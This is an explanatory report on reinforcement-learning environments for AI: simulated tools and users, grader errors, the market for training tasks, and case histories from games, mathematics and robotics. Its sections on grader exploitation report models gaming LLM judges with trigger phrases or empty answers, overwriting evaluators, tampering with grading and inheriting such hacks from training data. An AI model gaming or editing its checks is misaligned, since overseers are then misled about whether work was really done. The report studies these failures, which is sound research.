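Training with a real tool does not by itself make an agent robust. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested how well tool-using agents coped when tools returned errors, returned nothing or sent them to a different tool. To see whether simulated training caused the failures, the researchers replaced a simulated distance calculator with the real driving-distance service of Amap, a map provider, and trained the agents again. The same patterns of failure appeared, so fake tool responses were not the only cause. This fits the gains that Zuo and colleagues got from adding errors, since an agent whose tools always work has little chance to learn what to do when they fail.

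Simulated tools still need to match real ones in the details of their responses. *MCP-Persona* (2026) restored simulated tools to the exact state real tools had been in and compared the responses. A simple baseline simulator often mishandled valid but complex requests because it had invented restrictions. It also returned generic error messages where the real server gave specific ones. An agent trained on such responses could learn to avoid requests that would have worked, and would get little practice using error messages to find problems.

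Human users are harder to simulate than tools because they may be vague, change their minds or lose patience. UserRL is a set of training environments in which language models play the users. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a mid-sized open model trained there outperformed proprietary models, and tests with real people confirmed the improvement. But the simulated users were mostly cooperative.

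*MIMESIS* (2026) found that ordinary language models playing users can substantially distort how difficult a conversation is for the agent. The researchers trained a simulator with 9 billion parameters on human conversations and on 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the user. The advantage held for all nine simulated users in the final tests, none of which had been used in training. This suggests that data on how people behave can matter more for a simulated user than general ability. The nine test users were also language models, so the result shows that the advantage transfers between simulators, but not how large it would be with people.

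### Random mistakes by the grader

Theory predicts that random grading errors mainly slow learning, as long as the grader remains better than chance. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this by deliberately adding errors to an accurate grader. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three software tests each. With accurate grading, the model's average score on other problems rose from 0.487 to 0.890.

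They then swapped passes and fails for whole groups of attempts, choosing each group with a fixed probability. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point. Reversing 30% lowered it by about two points, and the model kept about 95% of its improvement. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. These figures are uncertain because there were only 90 test problems, and the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points. On graduate-level science questions, a single run with 30% noise scored almost the same as a single run without noise.

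The arithmetic of the update explains this tolerance. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If A is the correct advantage and p the probability of reversal, the average is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.3, 40% of the correct push remains, and it still points in the right direction.

At the same error rate, reversing the grades of single attempts lowered scores more than reversing the grades of whole groups. With 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 when single attempts were reversed and 0.891 when whole groups were, compared with 0.900 for accurate grading. One likely reason is that the two kinds of error have different effects when all eight attempts in a group fail. Reversing all eight grades leaves them equal, so nothing changes, but reversing one makes a wrong answer look like the only success. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and training strongly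 reinforces it.

Some models withstand more grader error than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grader error, including one in which Lv and colleagues reversed the scores on some questions in mathematics training. With scores reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when scores were reversed on 30% of questions.

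Some of the apparent tolerance may come from what a model already knows. Shao and colleagues found that training with completely random scores raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on the same test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct scores. Models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This matters for the field because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

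### Mistakes that recur on the same tasks

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem scored wrongly once would probably be scored correctly the next time. With a wrong answer key, the same scoring error recurs every time. Zhu and Kang (2026) show in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that these repeated errors are much more harmful.

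Zhu and Kang began with another claim by Shao and colleagues, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as much from incorrect answer keys as from correct ones. The answers marked incorrect came from the model itself. When Zhu and Kang rechecked them, at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and sometimes the checking software had not recognised the same answer in another form.

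After Zhu and Kang removed these, training on the remaining incorrect answers gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, and was no better than rewarding any answer in the right format. Even 10% wrong answer keys lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points at 100%. Yet the average training score was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, because the model could easily repeat its own mistakes.

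Ordinary human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks from a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries and found that 372 needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original tasks than after training on the corrected ones. This is some of the best evidence that grader errors also harm large models. A method that adjusts the update for the estimated error rate did not reliably help, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

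But a grader's recurring mistakes are not always harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a model on Python problems and compared grading by the original tests, which accept some wrong programs, with grading by a much larger set of tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training score by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems differed by only 0.2 points. The model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and training lasted 400 steps.

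Youden's index for a single task helps explain why a wrong key did more damage than a weak test. A weak test still accepts every right answer, so r is 1 and the index, r − w, cannot be negative. A wrong key rejects the right answer, so r is 0 and the index is negative whenever any wrong answer passes. The errors in the Python tests also offered no obvious trick to learn. The largest group of wrongly accepted programs contained 55, all different, and their share did not grow during training.

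Graders that wrongly reject answers usually cause moderate losses in performance. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 answers that mathematics checkers rejected were correct, often written in an unexpected format or notation. Repairing such errors raised one model's final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. One model answered in Chinese to get around a checker that rejected answers in English.

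### Mistakes that a model learns to exploit

Accuracy fell most when a model could cause the grader's mistakes at will. Gupta and Joshi give figures for Egashira and colleagues' experiments with trigger words on arithmetic tasks. Accuracy was 85.6% with a correct grader and 0.6% with one that passed any answer containing "python". When the trigger was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time, because it offered too little advantage over ordinary answers.

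Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses that nobody planted. Some pass an answer that contains only a colon or a phrase that usually introduces reasoning. In one training run, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another experiment, training collapsed in five of ten runs on math problems, mostly because the judge approved empty answers.

Judges can also reward style. In a study that used a judge to score the steps of a model's reasoning, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the model's responses. Much of the apparent progress had therefore come from the model learning to use wording that the judge scored highly.

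A better judge reduces the problem. Plesner and colleagues had language models predict whether programs would pass their tests, and used the predictions as scores in training. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with accurate grading. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's ratings kept rising. The researchers did one run per judge and did not identify what the model had learned to exploit.

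Researchers in the empty-answer experiment instead retrained their judge on the inputs that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two sets of problems. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges in 9% to 31% of cases.

### How reward hacking and its damage spread

A grader is even more vulnerable if the model can edit it. Wu and colleagues trained models on programming problems in an environment where they could overwrite the evaluator. At first the models failed to overwrite it and tried less often, but later they succeeded. Phi-4-mini eventually hacked the evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of problems legitimately.

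This rebound was most likely when honest successes were rare, as expected from the GRPO update. If every honest attempt at a task fails, only attempts that cheat can score above average. Tasks that are too hard therefore encourage reward hacking when the environment is flawed, rather than just wasting computing power as they would in a sound one.

Reward hacking can also pass from one model to another through training data. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models to imitate other models' solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. They then trained the six with reinforcement learning in an environment where they could overwrite the tests. Two of them, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to hack, but their true performance stopped improving rather than collapsing.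 The sample is too small to show that the bad examples made hacking more common, but the results suggest that they made it more severe.

This is a particular risk for self-improving systems, because each generation may train on the output of the last. Selecting that output by score would keep the hacks that earned high scores. When Khalifa and colleagues kept only solutions that had truly succeeded, the inherited hacking disappeared, but doing so requires a grader that the earlier model had not already exploited.

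Grader errors can also damage abilities outside the training task. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, grader errors that depended partly on an answer's format lowered its score on a school science test from 73.9% to 43.9%. A developer who tested only the model's mathematics would have missed this loss.

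## What AI companies buy and build

AI companies rarely publish controlled experiments on their largest models, but their purchases give some idea of what those models need. Since 2025, dozens of suppliers have been selling these companies training tasks and environments.

### The market for tasks and environments

Barber and Denain interviewed nine people about this market, got written answers from nine more, and asked another four to check the findings. Epoch AI published the study in early 2026. The study was informal. The participants were not a random sample, and suppliers have an interest in saying that good tasks are scarce. But a researcher at one of the newer AI companies confirmed the task prices that suppliers gave.

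| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A close copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

The Slack figure comes from a single interviewee. A copy of a website or program can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads its cost across them. If each copy supports 300 tasks, the close copy of Slack adds $1,000 per task and the simple website adds about $67.

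Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 suppliers of RL environments, most of which have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. They also say that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen suppliers, probably to keep prices down, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers, spends more overall and is building its own data team. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it has less need for copies.

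The market grew quickly. In February 2026, an executive at the data supplier Scale AI said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the prices in the table, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

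That is still little compared with the cost of computing power. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion. Environments can still matter a lot despite the lower spending. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, points out that an established industry can supply more computing power on demand, whereas it is hard to increase spending on environments quickly and still spend the money well.

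### Sales to Chinese companies

The same suppliers also sell to China. In November 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk reported that American companies were selling roughly $500 million of data to Chinese AI developers, and it found at least nine sellers. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian account of a Forbes investigation, gives the same figure for yearly spending by the six largest Chinese developers. Environments make up only part of that total. Some suppliers rely heavily on these sales. AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China, while the much larger Mercor got 2% of its revenue there in the second quarter of 2026.

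According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have reportedly bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work. A company that buys an untested environment may discover faults only after training on it. That is expensive, since attempts at tasks take more than 70% of the time in this kind of training, according to a study that ChinaTalk cites. An exclusive contract prevents the supplier from reselling the environment, but the supplier still knows which mistakes to avoid when it builds a similar one.

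Suppliers also have a reason to sell quickly, because their products lose value as models improve. But Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as one-time purchases that companies reuse for later models. Both can be true, because a good copy stays useful as long as the real site doesn't change much, while the tasks set in it become too easy. The company can then keep the copy and buy harder tasks for it.

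### What buyers want from a task

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. A model may reward hack by searching the internet for a published solution, for example. One supplier said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision. Reward hacking was still the chief concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

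Several interviewees also wanted tasks easy enough for a model to pass at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model always fails may be impossible. A supplier can rule this out by having a second person solve the task without seeing the answer.

Buyers also want tasks with a range of difficulty. One interviewee suggested a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it becomes able to do some that it always failed before, and the company can drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. Because pass rates depend on the model, a set of tasks that is ideal for one company may be too easy or too hard for another.

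Interviewees said the main limit on growth was quality control. Suppliers could find experts fairly easily, but managing them and checking their work was harder. For instance, contractors might secretly use a language model to write the tasks. One founder said the only thing keeping the company from earning more was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality. Self-play experiments suggest a similar limit, since small models that write their own tasks can collapse when faulty tasks aren't filtered out. A Python program can do much of that filtering for a number puzzle, but checking a task about preparing a financial report takes someone who knows what a good report looks like.

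Coding tasks are easier to check, so suppliers can produce them in bulk. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated method called SWE-rebench, which they expect AI companies to use in some form. It starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from about 30,000 repositories. It keeps those that the project accepted, that describe the problem well enough and that changed the project's tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and a script runs the tests before and after the change. At least one test must fail before the change, and every test must pass after it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the pull requests.

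Another method, SWE-smith, gets more tasks out of each repository by planting bugs in working code and keeping those that make a test fail. The planted bugs may be less realistic than bugs programmers make by accident. A company can use both methods on the same code, so private repositories are valuable. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired failed startups just for their code.

### Faults in tasks that look sound

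Anyone can now get many coding tasks for free. In July 2026 the company Prime Intellect released a common interface for 23 open collections, which contain about 198,000 tasks in software engineering, 28,600 in command-line work and 137,600 in web search. Buying these 365,000 tasks at the prices Barber and Denain found would cost between $73 million and $730 million.

However, many of the tasks were faulty. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes an audit of several of the coding collections. The company ran each task's tests on the unchanged code, where they should fail, and again with the official repair, where they should pass. It retried failures up to ten times to find tests that gave inconsistent results.

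| Collection | Tasks before the audit | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Some of the rejected tasks gave full marks to a model that did nothing. Others relied on a website that had changed or on software that no longer installed. The share for SWE-rebench V2 is low partly because whole programming languages were dropped when installation failed for most of their projects, so it overstates how many individual tasks were bad. The total of 365,000 still includes all 32,079 SWE-rebench V2 tasks.

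Even a task that passes this audit can give wrong scores. The programmer who wrote the official repair usually wrote the tests too, and they may require details missing from the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message. A model that fixes the bug in another way then fails. The audit can't detect this, because the official repair always passes its own tests. Prime Intellect has also seen models find ways to tamper with grading during its training runs. It now hides the tests until the model has finished, but the grader still runs on the virtual machine that the model used.

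The opposite mistake, accepting bad work, may be more common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured it in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test made of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Four maintainers, who look after the code for three of those projects, reviewed 296 solutions written by AI models and 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, without knowing which were which.

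The maintainers approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR adjusted for their strictness. If the maintainers approved 34% of a model's solutions, for example, the adjusted rate would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected solutions were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

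The models in the study may have been capable of better work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a solution after review. The study also included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR found some evidence that the maintainers' approval rate was rising more slowly than the test scores, but this difference largely disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best of their time.

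SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, but many training tasks work the same way. A clean repair and a clumsy one get the same score if both pass, so training doesn't favor the clean one. More tasks of this kind would make the model better at passing tests without teaching it what maintainers want. An additional grader could assess the code's style, but a language model used as that grader would have its own weaknesses.

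### How much a task should cost

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that AI companies should be willing to pay for better checking, because the computing power needed to train on a task costs more than the task itself. All three work at Mechanize, which builds and sells environments, so they would benefit if buyers accepted the argument.

Their estimate starts with an attempt that takes 500,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces. At $15 per million tokens, the price that customers then paid to use the model Grok 4, an attempt costs $7.50. The rest is multiplication:

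$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run  
$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400 per task

The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for August 2026. Erdil and colleagues considered 100,000 tokens typical in August 2025, which gave a total of $480. They predicted that within a year companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. A few months later, Barber and Denain's range was still lower, at $200 to $2,000.

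Whether expensive tasks are the better buy depends on how much computing power a bad task wastes. Suppose half of $200 tasks are usable, compared with nine in ten $1,000 tasks. If the company spends $2,400 on computing for every task it buys, each usable task costs $5,200 from the cheap supplier and about $3,800 from the expensive one. If computing costs only $240 per task, the cheap supplier's usable tasks cost less, at $880 each compared with about $1,400.

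The cheap supplier can still be the better deal at the higher computing cost if the company notices bad tasks early. If the company drops each bad task after one training run, it wastes $480 instead of $2,400, and a usable task costs about $3,300 from the cheap supplier and $3,600 from the expensive one. Impossible tasks are easy to notice because every attempt fails. A task whose grader accepts a trick is harder to notice because scores go up. Training on it can also make the model worse, which is a bigger loss than the wasted computing power. Expensive tasks are therefore easier to justify when the main danger is reward hacking.

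Greenblatt agreed that companies should spend more on environments but thought that Mechanize had overestimated typical spending, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Customers pay more for tokens than the tokens cost to produce, which alone could account for a factor of three, and many training tasks are short. He also expected companies to spend about ten times as much on computing for this training as on environments, because they could not scale up their buying of good environments fast enough to match their spending on computing.

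High prices also conflict with the number of tasks that Mechanize thinks AI needs. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1 trained on tasks that would take a person about six years of nonstop work. It estimates that if companies used as much computing power for this training as they do for pretraining, they would need roughly a thousand times as many hours of tasks, on the order of 10,000 years of nonstop work. At eight hours per task, that would be about 11 million tasks. At $2,000 each, they would cost $22 billion, more than OpenAI's projected budget for research computing in 2026.

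The starting figure is probably too high. It comes from assuming 600,000 mathematics problems at five minutes each, but DeepSeek reported using only 26,000 mathematics questions for reinforcement learning. The set also included coding tasks that would take a person longer, so the error could be between twofold and tenfold. Even so, companies could hardly buy that much work as individually handmade tasks. Barnett and colleagues suggest having models recreate existing software from a detailed description. A program can then check the copy's behaviour against the original's. They admit that thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering, and that models trained this way might not learn to manage a project or decide what to build.

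### Has a shortage held AI back?

Training on tasks has clearly improved frontier models. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later stages of training. OpenAI also used more computing power in those stages, so it is unclear from this history how much the tasks contributed. Results also vary among other developers. ChinaTalk reports that reinforcement learning accounted for most of the gains in Mistral Large 4, while more of the gains in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to come from imitating examples.

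Some people in the industry went further and concluded that poor environments had been holding models back and that good ones would soon cause a jump in ability. Greenblatt argued against this in September 2025. He wrote that companies had been improving their environments all along, which partly explained the previous year's steady progress, and that further improvement would be needed just to keep up the pace. He also argued that moving more staff to environments would take them away from other work that was nearly as useful.

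On this view, a shortage of good environments can slow progress without being the one thing that limits it. Greenblatt still expected better environments to be an important source of improvement. He accepted that a breakthrough in making them could speed up progress, but he saw no particular reason to expect one soon.

Progress did speed up afterwards, at least at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's findings at length. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9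 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This is faster than Greenblatt had expected, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about environments. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and said other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Better environments could be one of those causes. They could also be part of AI's contribution, since Anthropic's models may help build and check them. METR was confident only that faster growth in training compute was not responsible.

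METR also looked for limits on further progress and saw no evidence that a lack of data would significantly slow it in the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence from inside a leading company, and it counts against a severe shortage. But METR had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in its conclusion. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

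The finding also applies mainly to work that is easy to grade. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that most other AI tests also use well-defined, self-contained problems, whereas people at work often have to decide what needs doing and may disagree about whether the result is good. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much slower gains on such work than the tests suggest.

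A shortage of training environments is difficult to detect because tests tend to measure the skills for which companies have plenty of environments. Problems that a program can grade are easy to turn into both tests and training tasks. If a lack of environments were slowing AI progress on other skills, an index made of these tests would hardly show it.

Comparing mathematics with freelance work avoids part of this problem. A program can check the answers to Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and mathematics tasks need little or no environment. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The Remote Labor Index gives AI models real freelance projects, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's.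 The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

In the same report, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only about 21% of the freelance projects, though it could solve nearly all of the mathematics problems. This gap is consistent with environments for freelance work being scarce or poor, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to establish the cause. A freelance project may require a model to work with images or video, keep many files consistent and guess what a client would like, and a single visible fault can ruin it. AI companies may also have put more effort into mathematics because progress there was easier to measure.

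The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% also doesn't prove that the shortage is over. Anthropic may have bought or built better environments for this kind of work, but a stronger pretrained model or more computing power per project could also have raised the score. Claude Opus 5.5, another of its 2026 models, scored only about 21%, and it isn't clear from the scores alone why Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high.

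A missing environment also matters less if skills carry over from one kind of work to another, because a company could then train a model on plentiful coding tasks and still make it better at accounting. The Scale AI executive told Kantrowitz that there was proof of some carry-over but that it had fundamental limits. He added that models from different companies were becoming less alike as each company chose which skills to train. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees likewise said that mathematics tasks were easy to make but helped less with other abilities. If both are right, companies will have to keep building environments for each new kind of work they want AI to do.

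## Case histories: games, mathematics, robots, cars and hospitals

AI companies can buy a close copy of an office program for a few hundred thousand dollars. A simulated chessboard costs almost nothing, but nobody can yet simulate a kitchen or an intensive care ward accurately. Games, mathematics, robots, cars and hospitals show how much these differences have mattered. Developers in each field had some kind of environment but usually lacked something else, and the cost of making up for it varied greatly.

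### Games: exact rules, but not always a way to start

A short program can apply the rules of chess exactly, so chess has no sim-to-real gap. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to have AlphaZero play 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Two people playing one-hour games without a break would need about 5,000 years to play that many. After four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time.

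AlphaZero could learn without human games because even random moves sometimes lead to checkmate, so its first games included some wins to learn from. Later games stayed at the right difficulty because its opponent improved along with it.

StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, is much harder to start learning. DeepMind could run thousands of copies of the game as environments. But *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game has thousands of steps. A beginner acting at random will almost never build an army and win with it.

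DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone made it better than about 84% of ranked human players. After another 44 days of training, mostly against versions of itself, it was better than 99.8% of them. The human games remained useful during this stage because the training rewarded AlphaStar for following human strategies and penalized it for drifting too far from human play. In smaller test runs, agents trained without human data were far weaker.

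A system can also get started without recorded games. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a similarly complicated game, using detailed scoring rules written by its programmers. Human knowledge went into these rules instead of examples, with points for such things as collecting gold and destroying buildings. It took the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play, over ten months, before the system beat the world champions in 2019.

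### Mathematics: making formal problems out of ordinary ones

Mathematicians had an exact grader long before they had enough tasks for it. Lean is a programming language for proofs that lets a computer check every step. But people write most mathematics in ordinary language, which Lean can't read. miniF2F, a widely used collection of competition problems in formal languages, has only 488 problems. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains more than 100,000 theorems, but most are building blocks for other proofs and few resemble competition problems.

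DeepMind's AlphaProof got around this shortage by using a language model to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem (Hubert et al., *Olympiad-level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). AlphaProof then searched for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves, and trained on the ones Lean accepted. Before that, it had learned from a large body of code and mathematics and from about 300,000 steps of human proofs in Mathlib.

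Translation errors did little harm to AlphaProof's training. If the original problem was to show that n² + n is always even and the translator wrote "odd" by mistake, the new statement would be false. But AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it could still learn by finding a counterexample, and Lean would still check that counterexample correctly against the mistranslated statement. A mistranslation changes which problem the system practises on, whereas a mistake in a simulated website can teach a model something false about the real one.

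At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and DeepMind's geometry system solved a fourth, enough for a silver medal. People had first translated the problems into Lean. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on them for two to three days, while the human contestants had nine hours for the whole contest. The variants gave it tasks closer to its level, which a fixed collection of problems might not have contained.

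Two years later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes outside checks that also confirmed a 76,000-line version.

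A shortage of formal problems clearly no longer prevents AI from doing advanced mathematics. We can't tell from the proof how much translated problems contributed to this, because models also learn from ordinary mathematical writing and Alpöge guided the approach. People still have to check that a formal statement means what they intended. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to state, but it will be harder in subjects where mathematicians have yet to agree on the definitions.

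### Why robots can learn to walk in simulation

Robots act in a world whose rules nobody can write down exactly, but a rough approximation has been enough for walking. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the robotics company Figure built a virtual copy of its humanoid robot and had it try to walk millions of times. Figure said it got years of simulated experience in a few hours, and the resulting controller also worked on the physical robot. Almost every company that makes humanoid robots now uses this approach.

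*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) credits two techniques: measuring how the robot's motors respond and building that response into the simulator, and using domain randomization for conditions engineers can't measure precisely. Walking suits both techniques because much of the physics concerns the robot's own body, which engineers can measure, and the feet usually touch hard surfaces. A walking robot can also correct a small error with its next step. Scoring is fairly easy too, because the simulator always tracks whether the robot is upright and moving forward.

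Engineers still write detailed rewards to get good movements, and the robots remain poor at choosing where to put their feet. But the controllers can be very robust. The robotics company Skild AI trained one on 100,000 simulated bodies and tested it on robots it had not trained on. According to Understanding AI, a Skild model trained for the equivalent of 1,000 years could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed its legs in half.

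### Hammering a nail

Handling objects is harder to learn, partly for the same reason that StarCraft is. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated hand with 24 joints on four tasks. In one, it had to pick up a hammer and drive a nail all the way into a board.

They compared three ways of training the hand. The first used a score that recorded only success or failure. The second also gave credit for progress, such as getting the hammer closer to the nail. In the third, the hand imitated 25 successful demonstrations before practising with the success-only score. The table gives the hours of simulated practice needed for a 90% success rate.

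| Task | Success-only score | Shaped score | 25 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering a nail | Never learned | 50 | 6.1 |
| Moving a ball | Never learned | 98 | 5.8 |
| Opening a door | Never learned | 16 | 4.7 |
| Turning a pen | 322 | 96 | 3.3 |

The 50 hours amount to almost 90,000 two-second attempts. Random movements never drove in a nail, so with the success-only score every attempt scored the same and there was nothing to reinforce. The pen was the exception because random finger movements sometimes turned it the right way.

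Most of the demonstrations came from people wearing a special glove and a virtual reality headset. They were not enough by themselves, since a hand that only imitated them could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. They made early successes more likely, and the hand then improved through trial and error. The demonstrations also led to more natural movements and, in the ball task, to a policy that coped better with changes in the ball's size and weight.

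The experiment, now nearly a decade old, shows the value of a good start. Because it took place entirely in simulation, it can't show whether the learned movements would have worked on a real hand.

### The trouble with simulated objects

Even a robot that starts well can learn the wrong thing if simulated objects behave unrealistically. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) attributes the slow spread of simulation in this field to limited touch sensors and inaccurate models of motors. A robot that reorients a screwdriver in its fingers depends on small forces at several points of contact, and a slight error in the simulated friction can make the screwdriver slip.

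Simulators can already represent cloth, liquids and other difficult materials, according to *VIRAL* (2025). The main obstacle is setting them up correctly for the variety of things in everyday life. Somebody has to find the stiffness of each garment, the friction of each oil stain and the way each kind of food crumbles. The paper suggests that this may take more work than collecting data in the real world. Faster computers alone would not help much, because these properties have to be measured.

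The Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome the gap with scale and variety. For *MolmoB0T* (2026), its researchers generated 1.7 million demonstrations, or 5,704 hours, in 94,200 simulated environments, varying the lighting, friction and camera positions. They used a conventional planning program, not human operators, to work out how to grasp and move objects. The program was given every object's exact position, and the researchers discarded its failed attempts. The computing cost only $2 to $5 per hour of robot data.

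The resulting model, MolmoBot, was trained without any data from real robots. In 120 real-world trials of picking up an object and placing it somewhere, it succeeded 79.2% of the time. π0.5, a leading model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded 39.2% of the time.

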